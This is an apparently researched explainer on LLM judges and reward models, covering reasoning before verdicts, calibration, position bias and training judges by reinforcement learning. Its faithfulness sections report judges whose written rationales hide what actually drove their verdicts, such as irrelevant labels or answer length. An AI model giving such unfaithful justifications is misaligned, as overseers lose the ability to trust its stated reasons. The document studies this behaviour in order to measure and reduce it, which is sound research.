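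In the other test, the judges saw the correct answers to 600 difficult questions and decided whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered each one correctly. Their average accuracy was 96.5%. Changing the prompt moved it by only 0.4 points, but it affected which mistakes the judges made. Wrong answers that the judge accepted made up 81.3% of the errors with the minimal prompt and 52.4% with the long prompt, and nine of the ten judges became stricter. The reference labels came partly from the judges' own majority verdicts, which makes the accuracy figures less certain. The longer prompts added both examples and instructions, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

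For a reward function, that change could matter more than the 0.4 points. If the judge accepts a wrong answer, the policy is rewarded for a mistake and can learn to produce more like it, whereas a policy that misses a reward for a right answer may still earn it on another attempt. Two prompts with the same accuracy can therefore train different behaviour, as happened with GPT-3 and the neural network for the versatile negotiator.

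## Asking a prompted judge to reason before its verdict

A prompt can specify the criterion a judge should use, but the judge may still have to work something out before it can apply it. Suppose one answer gives 17 × 24 as 408 and another gives it as 418. A judge that must reply immediately has to work out which is correct in the computation behind a single token. If it can reason first, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. The total is then in the text, so the judge only has to find the answer that matches it.

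Lee and colleagues got small gains from rationales with a short prompt and smaller or no gains with a detailed one. Part of the reason may be that a rationale also makes the judge's probabilities more extreme.

### How one rationale hides the judge's uncertainty

Let x be the prompt, z a rationale and v a verdict. The probability of a verdict after reasoning is an average over all the rationales that the judge could write:

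$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid x)\, P(v \mid x, z)$$

There are too many possible rationales to compute this sum, so a program normally has the judge write one rationale and then reads the verdict probabilities that follow it. This gives only the last factor, P(v | x, z).

Suppose 60% of the possible rationales argue for answer A and 40% argue for answer B. Each rationale ends by naming its choice, so the judge gives that choice a probability of 0.99. Averaged over the rationales, the probability of A is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598, a split of about 60/40. But a program that samples one rationale will record either 99/1 or 1/99. Repeating the call at temperature 0 would not reveal the split either.

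Reasoning makes the judge more accurate when it moves this average towards the right answer. If B contains an arithmetic error that 90% of the rationales catch, the average for A becomes 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, and a single rationale leads to the right verdict about nine times out of ten. But if the answers differ only in tone, there may be nothing to check, and a single rationale just replaces an uncertain verdict with a confident one.

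Sampling several rationales and averaging their verdict probabilities recovers some of the judge's uncertainty, but it takes more calls and the estimate is still imprecise. In the 60/40 example, a majority of five sampled rationales would favour B about 32% of the time.

### Overconfident labels in Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic ran into this problem in *Constitutional AI* (2022), when they trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harmlessness. They gave their judge a conversation, two replies and one of 16 written principles, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful reply. They then used the probabilities the judge assigned to each verdict as labels to train a reward model.

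Reasoning before the verdict made larger models significantly more accurate on 438 test comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Averaging over five sampled rationales improved accuracy slightly more, whereas Lee and colleagues saw agreement fall when they averaged rationales sampled at higher temperatures.

The probabilities were less suitable as training labels because the rationale usually contained an explicit choice of the better reply, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1. Policies trained with these labels learned to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest value inside it. A range of 20% to 80% improved the results slightly. A range of 40% to 60% improved them further, and they used it for their main results.

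Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 0.99 corresponds to a score gap of log(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 between the two replies. Clamping the label to 0.60 reduces the gap to log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. But clamping can't recover the judge's original uncertainty. If the judge gave 0.99 to both an obvious choice and a close one, both end up with a label of 0.60.

Without reasoning, the judge's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated and worked much better as labels than 0s and 1s did. However, the labels without reasoning came from a pretrained model, while the labels with reasoning came from a model that had also gone through reinforcement learning. Since post-training tends to worsen calibration, reasoning may not be the only cause of the extreme probabilities. Crowdworkers judged the final assistant trained on labels with reasoning to be slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than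 the one trained on labels without reasoning.

### What reasoning does to the judgment distribution

Wang and colleagues measured the narrowing directly. Their judges were GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Prometheus 2, which specialises in evaluation). Each judge worked in three formats. In pointwise scoring, it rated one answer at a time from 1 to 9. In pairwise scoring, it rated two answers in the same prompt, and in pairwise ranking, it named the better of the two. For both pairwise formats, the researchers combined the results from the two orders of the answers. When the judge reasoned, it wrote a short explanation at temperature 0 before giving its scores or choice.

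The tests used RewardBench and 1,132 comparisons from MT-Bench on which the human raters were unanimous. With each of the four RewardBench categories counted separately, the mean of the judgment distribution was more accurate than the top token in 92 of 120 cases. In the two scoring formats, the mean was more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. The table gives the accuracy of the mean.

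| Judge | Format | RewardBench, reasoning | RewardBench, no reasoning | MT-Bench, reasoning | MT-Bench, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Pointwise scoring | 87.4% | 88.0% | 83.6% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4o | Pairwise scoring | 87.1% | 87.6% | 86.3% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | Pairwise ranking | 88.6% | 90.5% | 87.3% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pointwise scoring | 72.7% | 79.3% | 78.7% | 81.5% |
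| Llama 3.1 8B | Pairwise scoring | 72.1% | 76.8% | 82.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pairwise ranking | 74.2% | 68.6% | 80.0% | 76.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Pointwise scoring | 63.8% | 72.1% | 62.6% | 74.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Pairwise scoring | 68.1% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Pairwise ranking | 63.9% | 59.1% | 73.5% | 65.5% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Pointwise scoring | 64.6% | 75.2% | 72.1% | 81.6% |
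| Prometheus 2 7B | Pairwise scoring | 70.5% | 70.8% | 78.3% | 80.9% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Pairwise ranking | 69.7% | 48.8% | 75.4% | 33.4% |

The score distributions were narrower after reasoning in every setting where Wang and colleagues compared their spread. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses pointwise from 1 to 9, the average standard deviation was 0.82 points without reasoning and 0.31 with it. With so little spread, the mean score is close to the most likely score, so using the mean has much less advantage.

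The effect of reasoning depends on how the program reads the score. In pointwise scoring on RewardBench, removing the reasoning raised the four judges' accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when the program took the mean, but by only 1.4 points when it took the top token. For GPT-4o, reasoning raised accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1% with the top token but lowered it from 88.0% to 87.4% with the mean.

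The loss of information is clearer in RewardBench pairs where GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both answers. The mean of its score distribution was still higher for the better answer in 72% of these pairs without reasoning, but in only 64% with reasoning.

The main exception is pairwise ranking with the small judges, all of which needed the explanation. Without it, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small model struggles to compare two answers in one step, so reasoning helps it more than the narrower distribution hurts it. Pairwise scoring avoids most of the problem, perhaps because writing a score for each answer is an intermediate step.

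Reasoning also improved GPT-4o's ranking accuracy on MT-Bench, from 85.9% to 87.3%. But the mean squared error of its predicted preferences against the human labels rose from 0.101 to 0.136. The judge picked the right answer more often but predicted less accurately how strongly people preferred it. Reasoning would help here if a program needs only the winner, but it might not if the program uses the probabilities as training labels.

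Reasoning also changed the form of position bias. When GPT-4o ranked answers on RewardBench, swapping their order moved its preference by an average of 0.086 with reasoning and 0.087 without, on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean squared change was 0.083 with reasoning and 0.037 without. With reasoning, the mean and mean squared changes are almost equal, which is possible only if most changes were close to 0 or 1, so the judge usually kept its preference but occasionally reversed it completely. Averaging the preferences from the two orders turns a complete reversal into an uninformative 0.5, whereas smaller shifts often leave a usable preference.

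Wang and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy when GPT-4o ranked whole lists of answers. On MT-Bench, it was 85.9% accurate when it wrote the list directly and 83.5% when it first compared every pair. On RM-Bench, the figures were 69.4% and 61.7%. The intermediate comparisons did reduce position bias, however.

The study used only one reasoning prompt per format, each asking for a short explanation, and did not average over many rationales. It also tested models that are now several generations old. Its results are evidence against asking for a brief explanation before reading the probabilities, but they don't rule out a benefit from longer reasoning.

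### Switching longer reasoning on and off

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested longer reasoning with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Users can switch these models' reasoning mode on or off, so the same weights can serve as both the reasoning and the non-reasoning judge. They compared the two modes on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and counted the tokens each mode used.

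The gains came mainly from mathematics and code. On safety and knowledge questions, reasoning helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. The table shows the overall results from the experiments on choosing between the two modes.

| Judge | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Tokens used with reasoning, relative to without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | about 19 times |
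| Qwen3 4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | about 6 times |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | about 6 times |

The number of extra tokens also depends on the material. The 4-billion-parameter judge used 3.4 times as many tokens with reasoning on WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, and 11.2 times as many on another preference dataset, Magpie Ultra. This matters for a reward function because training may call the judge on every answer the policy generates.

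Zhang and colleagues also read individual cases and found that reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something. One mathematics problem was to count the factors of 7 in 50!, the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. The correct count is eight, because there are seven multiples of 7 in that range and 49 contributes an extra factor. One answer missed the extra factor. The judge chose that answer with reasoning off because its explanation was more detailed, but with reasoning on it worked out the total and chose the correct answer.

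The judge didn't need to reason first when the difference between two answers was obvious. For example, when one answer attributed the colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide, the judge was right with or without reasoning.

In other cases, reasoning made the judgment worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to judges widening the evaluation to include irrelevant considerations. In their example, a medical multiple-choice question, the judge with reasoning on discussed the patient's dominant arm and the frequency of a tuning fork, then chose the wrong answer. But it had also mistaken a wrong option for the correct one, so missing knowledge may explain the error as well as the digressions do. The judge with reasoning off was right, but partly because the answer it chose committed to a single option. Neither judge had clearly verified the medical facts. A judge can check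 a sum by reasoning from the numbers in the problem, but it can't use reasoning to look up a fact that the model has learned wrongly.

Because the benefit of reasoning varies so much, Zhang and colleagues trained a router, a small network that switches reasoning on or off for each case. On data like its training data, the router matched and often exceeded the accuracy of constant reasoning with about half the computation. Asking the judge itself whether it needed to reason about a case did not work, because the Qwen3 models output "yes" more than 99% of the time.

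These results come from a different comparison than those of Wang and colleagues, which they seem to contradict. Wang and colleagues compared a short explanation, which they counted as reasoning, with no explanation. Zhang and colleagues compared long reasoning with a short explanation, because their prompt still asked for one when reasoning was off. They also read only the final verdict, so a narrower distribution could not lower their accuracy figures.

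A short explanation may be too short to verify anything. In pointwise scoring on RewardBench's mathematics and code, Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.9% without an explanation and 70.2% with one, even though long reasoning helped the Qwen3 judges most in these subjects. The models also differ, since Qwen3's training included long reasoning on problems with checkable answers. Although that training was not aimed at judging, the skill carried over to judging mathematics and code.

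### Judging an agent's progress step by step

*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests rewards for individual steps, whereas the studies so far compare finished answers. Its agents act in text-based environments, such as a simulated household or a shopping website. After each step, a judge reads the goal and everything that has happened so far, then rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to the goal. The benchmark has 2,454 recorded action sequences with a reference reward at every step.

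The researchers measured the error with the EPIC distance, which here depends only on the correlation ρ between the predicted and the reference rewards:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The measure is 0 for a perfect correlation and about 0.71 for no correlation. Because it uses correlation, rating every step too high by the same amount doesn't change a judge's score.

Reasoning reduced the average error of a Qwen3 14B judge from 0.424 to 0.349. For a single sequence, those errors would correspond to correlations of about 0.64 and 0.76. The error fell in all five environments. It fell most in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, from 0.542 to 0.371. In BlocksWorld, where the agent rearranges stacks of blocks, it fell only from 0.466 to 0.436.

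Shen and colleagues read the rationales and found that the judges tracked the state of the environment and worked out what the goal required. Written intermediate results are plausibly useful for this. To tell whether an agent has made progress towards heating a mug, for example, the judge needs the mug's current location, which may come from several steps earlier.

More reasoning barely reduced the error further. The judge based on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, had an error of 0.324 with low reasoning effort and 0.322 with medium effort.

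Shen and colleagues got a lower error, 0.297, by having the language model describe the situation rather than score it. The model converts the text into a list of objects and their attributes, such as a mug whose location is the table, and writes the goal in the same form. A separate program then computes the reward from the similarity between the current state and the goal. Reasoning helped here too, reducing the error with gpt-oss-20b from 0.36 to 0.30. Since the model didn't choose the reward, the gain must have come from a better description of the situation.

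### Evidence on stronger judges

It is harder to say how much reasoning helps the strongest current models. Norman and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning off, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested only reasoning models, so neither study isolates the effect.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges including GPT-5-Chat, using a main prompt that asked for a detailed explanation before the verdict. When the researchers told the judges to give only the verdict, consistency got worse across much of the test, on both easy and hard questions. This suggests that explanations can still make newer judges more stable, but it doesn't show that they make the verdicts more accurate.

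The result also differs from Wang and colleagues' finding on position bias, in which judges' reversals were more extreme with reasoning. The models and measures were different, so reasoning may stabilise some judges' verdicts while making the remaining reversals more severe.

### Whether the rationale produces the verdict

A rationale written before the verdict may not reflect how the judge decided, but removing it shows whether it had any effect. Prometheus's ranking accuracy on MT-Bench fell by 42 points without its explanation, so the explanation must have influenced many of its verdicts.

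A rationale can influence the verdict without giving the real reasons for it. Suppose a judge favours an answer because it is longer. It might write that the answer is "more thorough", and this sentence could raise the probability of choosing that answer from 0.60 to 0.99. The rationale would have strengthened the verdict, but the judge would have written it because of the answer's length. Researchers call a rationale faithful if it reflects what determined the verdict.

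#### Changing a label while the text stays the same

One test of faithfulness is to add an irrelevant label to an answer and see whether the verdict follows it. *The Silent Judge* (2025) used labels such as a date of 1950 or 2025, or a claim about who wrote the answer. It then swapped the labels and counted how often the verdict changed and how often the rationale acknowledged the label. A judge that often follows the label but rarely mentions it is giving unfaithful reasons.

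The judges consistently favoured answers labelled new over those labelled old. They also preferred answers attributed to an expert over those attributed to an ordinary person, and preferred both over answers attributed to a language model or an unknown source. The text was the same each time, so the labels must have caused the shift. The paper calls this "unacknowledged shortcut bias".

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) also tested whether the explanation changes. Their judges compared two summaries, one from a language model and one from an older method that extracts sentences from the source. The researchers showed each pair without labels, with correct labels, with reversed labels, and with official-looking badges that carried no information. In another condition, they showed the reversed labels first and then the correct ones.

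If the verdict stays the same when the labels are reversed, the explanation should stay much the same too. To check this, the researchers turned each explanation into a vector that represents its meaning and measured the distance between the two explanations e₁ and e₂:

$$\delta(e_1,e_2) = \frac{1-\cos(e_1,e_2)}{2}$$

Vectors pointing in the same direction have a distance of 0, and opposite ones have a distance of 1. A second measure checks whether the explanation's wording shifts to match the label, for example by describing a summary in terms that fit a language model because the summary is labelled as written by one.

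Tapwal and colleagues found that labels and badges substantially influenced the judges' decisions and explanations. The distance measure needs care because two runs of the same prompt can also produce differently worded explanations. Movement towards the false label is stronger evidence of the labels' influence, since random variation in wording should not favour it.

#### What a missing cue can and cannot prove

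A judge's rationale can affect its verdict even if it leaves out another influence. For example, a judge might find an arithmetic error in an answer by redoing the calculation in its rationale, and rely on that finding, but also lean slightly towards an answer labelled "expert" without mentioning the label. Removing the calculation from the rationale could still change the verdict.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes this argument about reasoning in general, using questions that come with a hint. Some reasoning that never mentioned the hint still counted as faithful on other tests, including one that replaces the reasoning with meaningless filler to see whether the answer depends on it. The findings held when the researchers kept only cases where the reasoning did not refer to the hint at all.

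Detecting whether a rationale acknowledges a cue is also error-prone. The researchers used gpt-oss-20b to flag reasoning that admitted the hint's influence, but only 36% of the cases it flagged were correct according to human annotations. For GPT-4o, the figure was 80%. A study that relies on a weak detector could therefore seriously misjudge how often models admit to using a cue.

Bai and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence that good results don't require accurate reasoning. In another part of their training method, a model criticised its own harmful reply and then rewrote it. The largest model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. When the researchers skipped the criticism, small models wrote worse revisions, while large models did almost as well. The criticism therefore contributed little to the large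 models' revisions, even though it appeared to explain them. Because this was a rewriting task, it shows only that a judge's written reasoning could likewise contribute little to its verdict.

#### Information that the verdict leaves out

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, looked for the basis of verdicts in the judges' activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. They tested 50 open judges on difficult pairs of answers from the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer looks better. The judges' verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after the researchers averaged over both orders of presenting the answers.

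The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a judge's activations, to predict the human label. It was right 84.6% of the time. However, always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9% on these pairs, so the probe could have been relying mostly on length. After they removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probe still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they trained it on shuffled labels.

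So the judges' activations contained some information about the better answer that their verdicts did not reflect. A judge that gives a confident rationale for the wrong answer may still have had the information to choose correctly. However, the probe needed human labels, and it gave no advantage on two tasks where judges scored single answers against a rubric.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also edited the activations of 41 judges. Edits about 58% of the way through the layers were typically enough to reverse the verdict, but the verdict became directly readable only at about 91%. They did not test written rationales, so it remains open whether reasoning would bring out the missing information or lead the judge to justify the choice it already favoured.

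#### Fixing the evidence before the choice

Tapwal and colleagues tried to make it harder for a judge to tailor its rationale to a preferred verdict. In their method, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting passages from the source as evidence. The program then locks the notes, and the judge scores the summaries using only them. The scores determine the ranking. Both the verdicts and the explanations were much less sensitive to labels than with the ordinary prompt.

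The lock prevents the judge from rewriting its evidence after it has chosen, but the notes may already be biased. If the judge can see a label while it writes them, the label may affect which passages it quotes. Leaving labels out of the prompt is a simpler protection. Length and a confident tone are harder to remove because they are part of the answer. Tapwal and colleagues found that both could sway verdicts and explanations even when the summaries were otherwise identical.

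## Training judges to reason

Developers can prompt a judge to check an answer before giving its verdict, but prompting can't make the judge better at checking. They can train it to check better if they have cases where they already know the right verdict.

### The training recipe

Most recent methods treat the judge itself as the policy and train it by reinforcement learning:

1. Developers collect pairs of answers, with a label for the better one.
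2. The judge reads a pair and writes several rationales, each ending in a verdict.
3. A program compares each verdict with the label and rewards a match.
4. An algorithm, usually GRPO, makes the successful rationales and verdicts more likely and the others less likely.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) had their judge make five attempts at each pair of responses, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If three of the five are correct, the average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong one −1.22. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

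Other developers give a wrong verdict a reward of −1 instead of 0. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so the advantages in this example would stay the same. But when Whitehouse and colleagues tried a negative reward, accuracy fell from 73.4% to 70.8% on RM-Bench and rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench. These changes may just be chance differences between training runs, unless their program treated unreadable verdicts separately. Gaps of two or three points between trained judges therefore call for some caution.

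### Where the labels come from

Many of the labels come from existing preference datasets. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined general preference pairs with pairs of better and worse solutions in mathematics and code.

J1 needed no human labels. Of its 22,000 training pairs, 5,000 use mathematics questions, and the worse answer in each is one that failed to reach the known result. The other 17,000 use prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For these, a language model altered the user's instruction and answered the altered version. If the user asked for a vegetarian dinner menu for six, the altered instruction might ask for a lunch menu for two, and the answer to that should be a worse reply to the original request. This gives even open-ended requests a known better answer. But it mainly teaches the judge to notice answers that don't follow the instruction,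 and answers can be bad in other ways.

### Keeping the rationale useful

The reward depends only on the verdict. A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so training also reinforces poor rationales that happen to end in the correct verdict. Over many attempts, a rationale that finds a real error should still receive more reward, because it leads to the correct verdict more often.

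Developers can also begin by training a judge on explanations written by stronger models. Chen and colleagues did this for some of their RM-R1 judges before reinforcement learning, using models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain why the preferred answer was better. RM-R1's prompt sets out different reasoning steps for different kinds of task. For mathematics and code, the judge solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its own solution. For chat, it writes a weighted list of criteria, justifies them and applies them.

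A model that is given the label can write a rationale that reaches it without working through the problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, saw this when collecting starting rationales for their judge, DeepSeek-GRM. For some examples they told the model which answer was better, and some of the resulting rationales took shortcuts, especially on reasoning problems. Leaving out the hinted rationales lowered the judge's average accuracy from 68.8% to 68.0%, and leaving out the unhinted ones lowered it to 67.4%.

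A correct verdict still doesn't guarantee good reasons. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a direct check, in which GPT-5.5 turns a human evaluator's written feedback into a list of three to seven points and matches the claims in the judge's critique to them. The score is:

$$F1 = \frac{2M}{a+h}$$

M is the total strength of the matches, a is the number of claims in the critique, and h is the number of human points. A critique with six claims that fully matches three of four human points scores 6/10, or 0.6. A judge that always picks the right answer could still score poorly.

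### From imitation to reinforcement learning

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained their judges by imitation alone. Their direct verifier scores a solution by the probability it assigns to "Yes", and their reasoning verifier writes a step-by-step check before scoring.

The training rationales came from Gemini 1.0 Pro, which checked solutions to school mathematics problems with a correct solution in view. Only rationales that reached the right verdict were kept. Without the correct solution to refer to, this filter would have let through many lucky guesses. The reasoning verifier never saw the reference solutions.

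In one test problem, a Netflix subscription costs $10 and two other services cost $10 each, with 20% off those two as a bundle. A proposed solution overlooked the word "each" and priced the bundle at $8. A scalar verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The reasoning verifier calculated that the bundle costs $16 and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015 over 32 rationales.

Critique-out-Loud, another method from 2024, has the model write a critique and then uses a separate output layer to score the response. Liu and colleagues rebuilt it on Google's Gemma 2 27B and found that the score hardly varied, even when the critique changed a lot. Averaging eight samples raised accuracy only from 68.5% to 68.8%.

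EvalPlanner (2025) plans an evaluation, carries it out and gives a verdict. It learned through two rounds of DPO, while J1 learned through GRPO from attempts it had just written. Both used the same 22,000 pairs. On PPE, a benchmark that combines human preferences with questions whose answers a program can check, the 8-billion-parameter J1 scored 59.8% and EvalPlanner 54.1%. With 70 billion parameters, J1 scored 69.6% and EvalPlanner 67.9%, although EvalPlanner was half a point ahead on RewardBench. J1 did about as well with an EvalPlanner-style prompt as with its own, so the training method is more likely than the prompt to explain its lead on PPE.

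Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version of J1 that earned a reward only if it judged a pair of answers correctly in both orders. On JudgeBench, this raised the share of pairs that the 8-billion-parameter judge got right in both orders from 42.0% to 45.4%.

*GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) groups RM-R1 with the Reward Reasoning Models of Guo and colleagues (2025), which also write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. GRAM-R² returns to imitation, on a much larger scale. Wang, Mu and colleagues first used 40,500 pairs with human feedback to train a separate model to explain why the preferred answer in a pair is better. This model wrote rationales for a million more labelled pairs, and the judge learned from these. The judge then labelled 1.5 million new pairs in three rounds and learned from those labels too, after a majority vote and a confidence filter had removed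 the doubtful ones. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) had already used unlabelled data to train a generative reward model, but without written reasoning.

### How DeepSeek-GRM produces a score

DeepSeek-GRM, a version of Gemma 2 27B, reads a question with one or more answers. It writes weighted criteria for that question, called principles, then critiques each answer, and finally scores each from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues call this pointwise scoring, although the judge reads the answers together.

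In one example, a student asks for an exam review of behavioural neuroscience that explains ideas through analogies. DeepSeek-GRM weighted the depth of the analogies and the coverage of the subject at 30% each, and clarity and engagement at 20% each. It scored the two answers 8 and 9, and the reference label also favoured the higher-scored answer. A scalar reward model built on the same base model preferred the other one.

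The principles have to be good to help. On the hard chat items in RewardBench, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with its own, and 77.8% with only the principles that had led to correct scores. Gemma 2 27B rose from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and 68.0% with the filtered ones. The filter relied on the reference labels, which a judge working alone would not have, so the filtered scores only show how much good principles could help.

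Liu and colleagues therefore trained the judge to write better principles. In the first stage, they trained it to imitate sampled principles and critiques whose scores agreed with the labels. They left out examples as too easy if the sampling model got them right on all three attempts. In the second stage, they trained the judge with GRPO, using a reward of +1 if it gave the better answer the strictly highest score and −1 otherwise. This stage raised average accuracy from 68.8% to 69.9%.

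Whole-number scores often tie, so the judge can repeat the process, with the answers in a new random order each time, and a program adds up the scores:

$$S_i = \sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{i,j}$$

Here s is the score of answer i in sample j, and k is the number of samples. If the first answer's scores across four samples are 7, 8, 6 and 8, and the second's are 7, 7, 7 and 6, the totals are 29 and 27.

Some samples contain poor principles or mistaken critiques, so Liu and colleagues trained a second, scalar model to predict whether a sample's scores are correct. They keep the half of the samples with the highest predictions and add up only their scores. The table gives the average accuracy on RewardBench, the two parts of PPE, and RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness.

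| Samples | All samples | Best half, chosen by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1, always taking the most probable token | 69.9% | not applicable |
| 1, drawn at random | 67.9% | not applicable |
| 8 | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32 | 71.0% | 72.8% |

Liu and colleagues report that 32 samples gain 3.1 points over a single random sample. The gain is 1.1 points over a single run that always takes the most probable token, for about 32 times the computation. The filter adds another 1.8 points, though some of that comes from what the second model learned from labels. Using only the sample that the filter ranked highest gave 71.5%, which is better than adding up all 32.

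On RewardBench, this judge scored 88.5% with 32 samples, about the same as a 671-billion-parameter version scored in one run (88.4%). The larger version received only a shortened first stage of training, which gives sampling an advantage over size in this comparison.

### Voting over verdicts

Voting would help much more if the samples made independent mistakes. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time and gives five independent verdicts. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

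$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.7^{k}\, 0.3^{5-k} = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837$$

The majority would be right 83.7% of the time with five votes and about 99% of the time with 31.

In practice the votes come from one model reading the same pair, so they share many errors. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time on half of the pairs and guesses at random on the other half. Its average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority vote of five is right on 99.1% of the easy pairs and 50% of the hard ones, or 74.6% overall. More votes cannot raise this above 75%. On pairs where the judge is wrong more often than right, voting lowers accuracy.

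The measured gains are small:

| Judge | Test | One verdict | With voting | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1, 8 billion | PPE | 59.8% | 61.3% | 32 |
| J1, 70 billion | PPE | 69.6% | 70.4% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | PPE, checkable answers | 59.5% | 60.4% | 32 |
| GRAM-R², 8 billion | RM-Bench | 85.7% | 86.1% | 16 |
| GRAM-R², 8 billion | JudgeBench | 81.0% | 81.6% | 16 |

After 32 votes, most of the remaining errors should be on pairs where the judge is wrong more often than right. This suggests that the larger J1 favors the wrong answer on nearly 30% of the pairs. The evidence for shared errors is indirect, because accuracy doesn't measure how often two samples get the same pair wrong.

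Position bias is one likely cause. J1's PPE scores use only one order for each pair of answers. On the checkable questions, swapping the answers changed the larger judge's verdict 21.9% of the time. Another cause is that the judge can't solve the problem. On PPE's coding questions, DeepSeek-GRM scored 50.1% with one sample and 49.9% with 32, no better than guessing. When Liu and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt, it scored 86.6%.

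Averaging scores can also break ties. When Whitehouse and colleagues averaged 32 scores per answer from a version of J1 that rates each answer alone, its accuracy on PPE's checkable questions rose from 65.0% to 74.8%. Before averaging, 13.7% of the pairs were ties, which counted as errors. Breaking those ties at random would have raised accuracy to about 71.9%, so better judgement accounts for only around 3 of the 9.8 points gained.

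### Reflecting only when the first verdict is unsure

To avoid long rationales on easy comparisons, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, built a judge on Qwen3 14B that first answers "A" or "B" with a single token. A program then measures its confidence:

$$c = |\log P(A) - \log P(B)|$$

The program accepts the verdict if c is at least 5, which means the judge gives its choice a probability of at least 99.3%. Otherwise, the judge writes a reflection and then a second verdict.

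A judge that reflects on its first verdict could easily end up just defending it. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues used every training pair twice, once with "A" inserted as the first verdict and once with "B". One of the two is always wrong, so a judge that always repeated the first verdict would be right only half the time. The reward depended on the final verdict, and GRPO did not train the first one directly.

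| CAMEL version | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict only | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 76.8% |
| Reflects when unsure | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% | 81.1% |
| Always reflects | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% | 82.9% |

Always reflecting added 6.1 points, while reflecting only when the judge was unsure added 4.3. Zhu and colleagues' main result, 82.9%, comes from the version that always reflects.

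The method works only if judges are more likely to be wrong when their confidence is low. This was true of Qwen3 14B on all three training datasets. But Qi and colleagues found judges whose confidence did not predict whether they were right, so developers would need to check this for each judge.

### What reasoning adds when the model and data stay the same

CAMEL's results exaggerate the effect of reflection, because reinforcement learning directly trained only the final verdict. Zhu and colleagues also tested three other versions of Qwen3 14B with and without reflection. Each cell lists the figure without reflection first, then the figure with it.

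| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training as a judge | 81.9%, 83.3% | 71.1%, 73.2% | 62.6%, 65.0% | 71.9%, 73.8% |
| Imitation of correct verdicts | 90.6%, 90.5% | 72.7%, 72.7% | 64.8%, 66.1% | 76.0%, 76.4% |
| GRPO without inserted verdicts | 91.2%, 90.0% | 83.5%, 84.0% | 62.9%, 74.2% | 79.2%, 82.7% |

On RM-Bench, the GRPO judge scored 83.5% without reflecting, nearly as high as CAMEL with constant reflection. So reinforcement learning can produce almost all of the RM-Bench gain even when the judge writes no rationale at test time. Reflection made a large difference only on JudgeBench, where it added 11.3 points, or about 40 of the 350 pairs, and it slightly lowered accuracy on RewardBench. The inserted verdicts seem to matter little on average, since constant reflection scored 82.9% with them and 82.7% without.

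Removing the principles, which are one part of DeepSeek-GRM's reasoning, had a similar effect. Average accuracy fell from 69.9% to 67.5%, and from 70.6% to 68.0% with eight samples, so extra samples did not make up for the missing principles.

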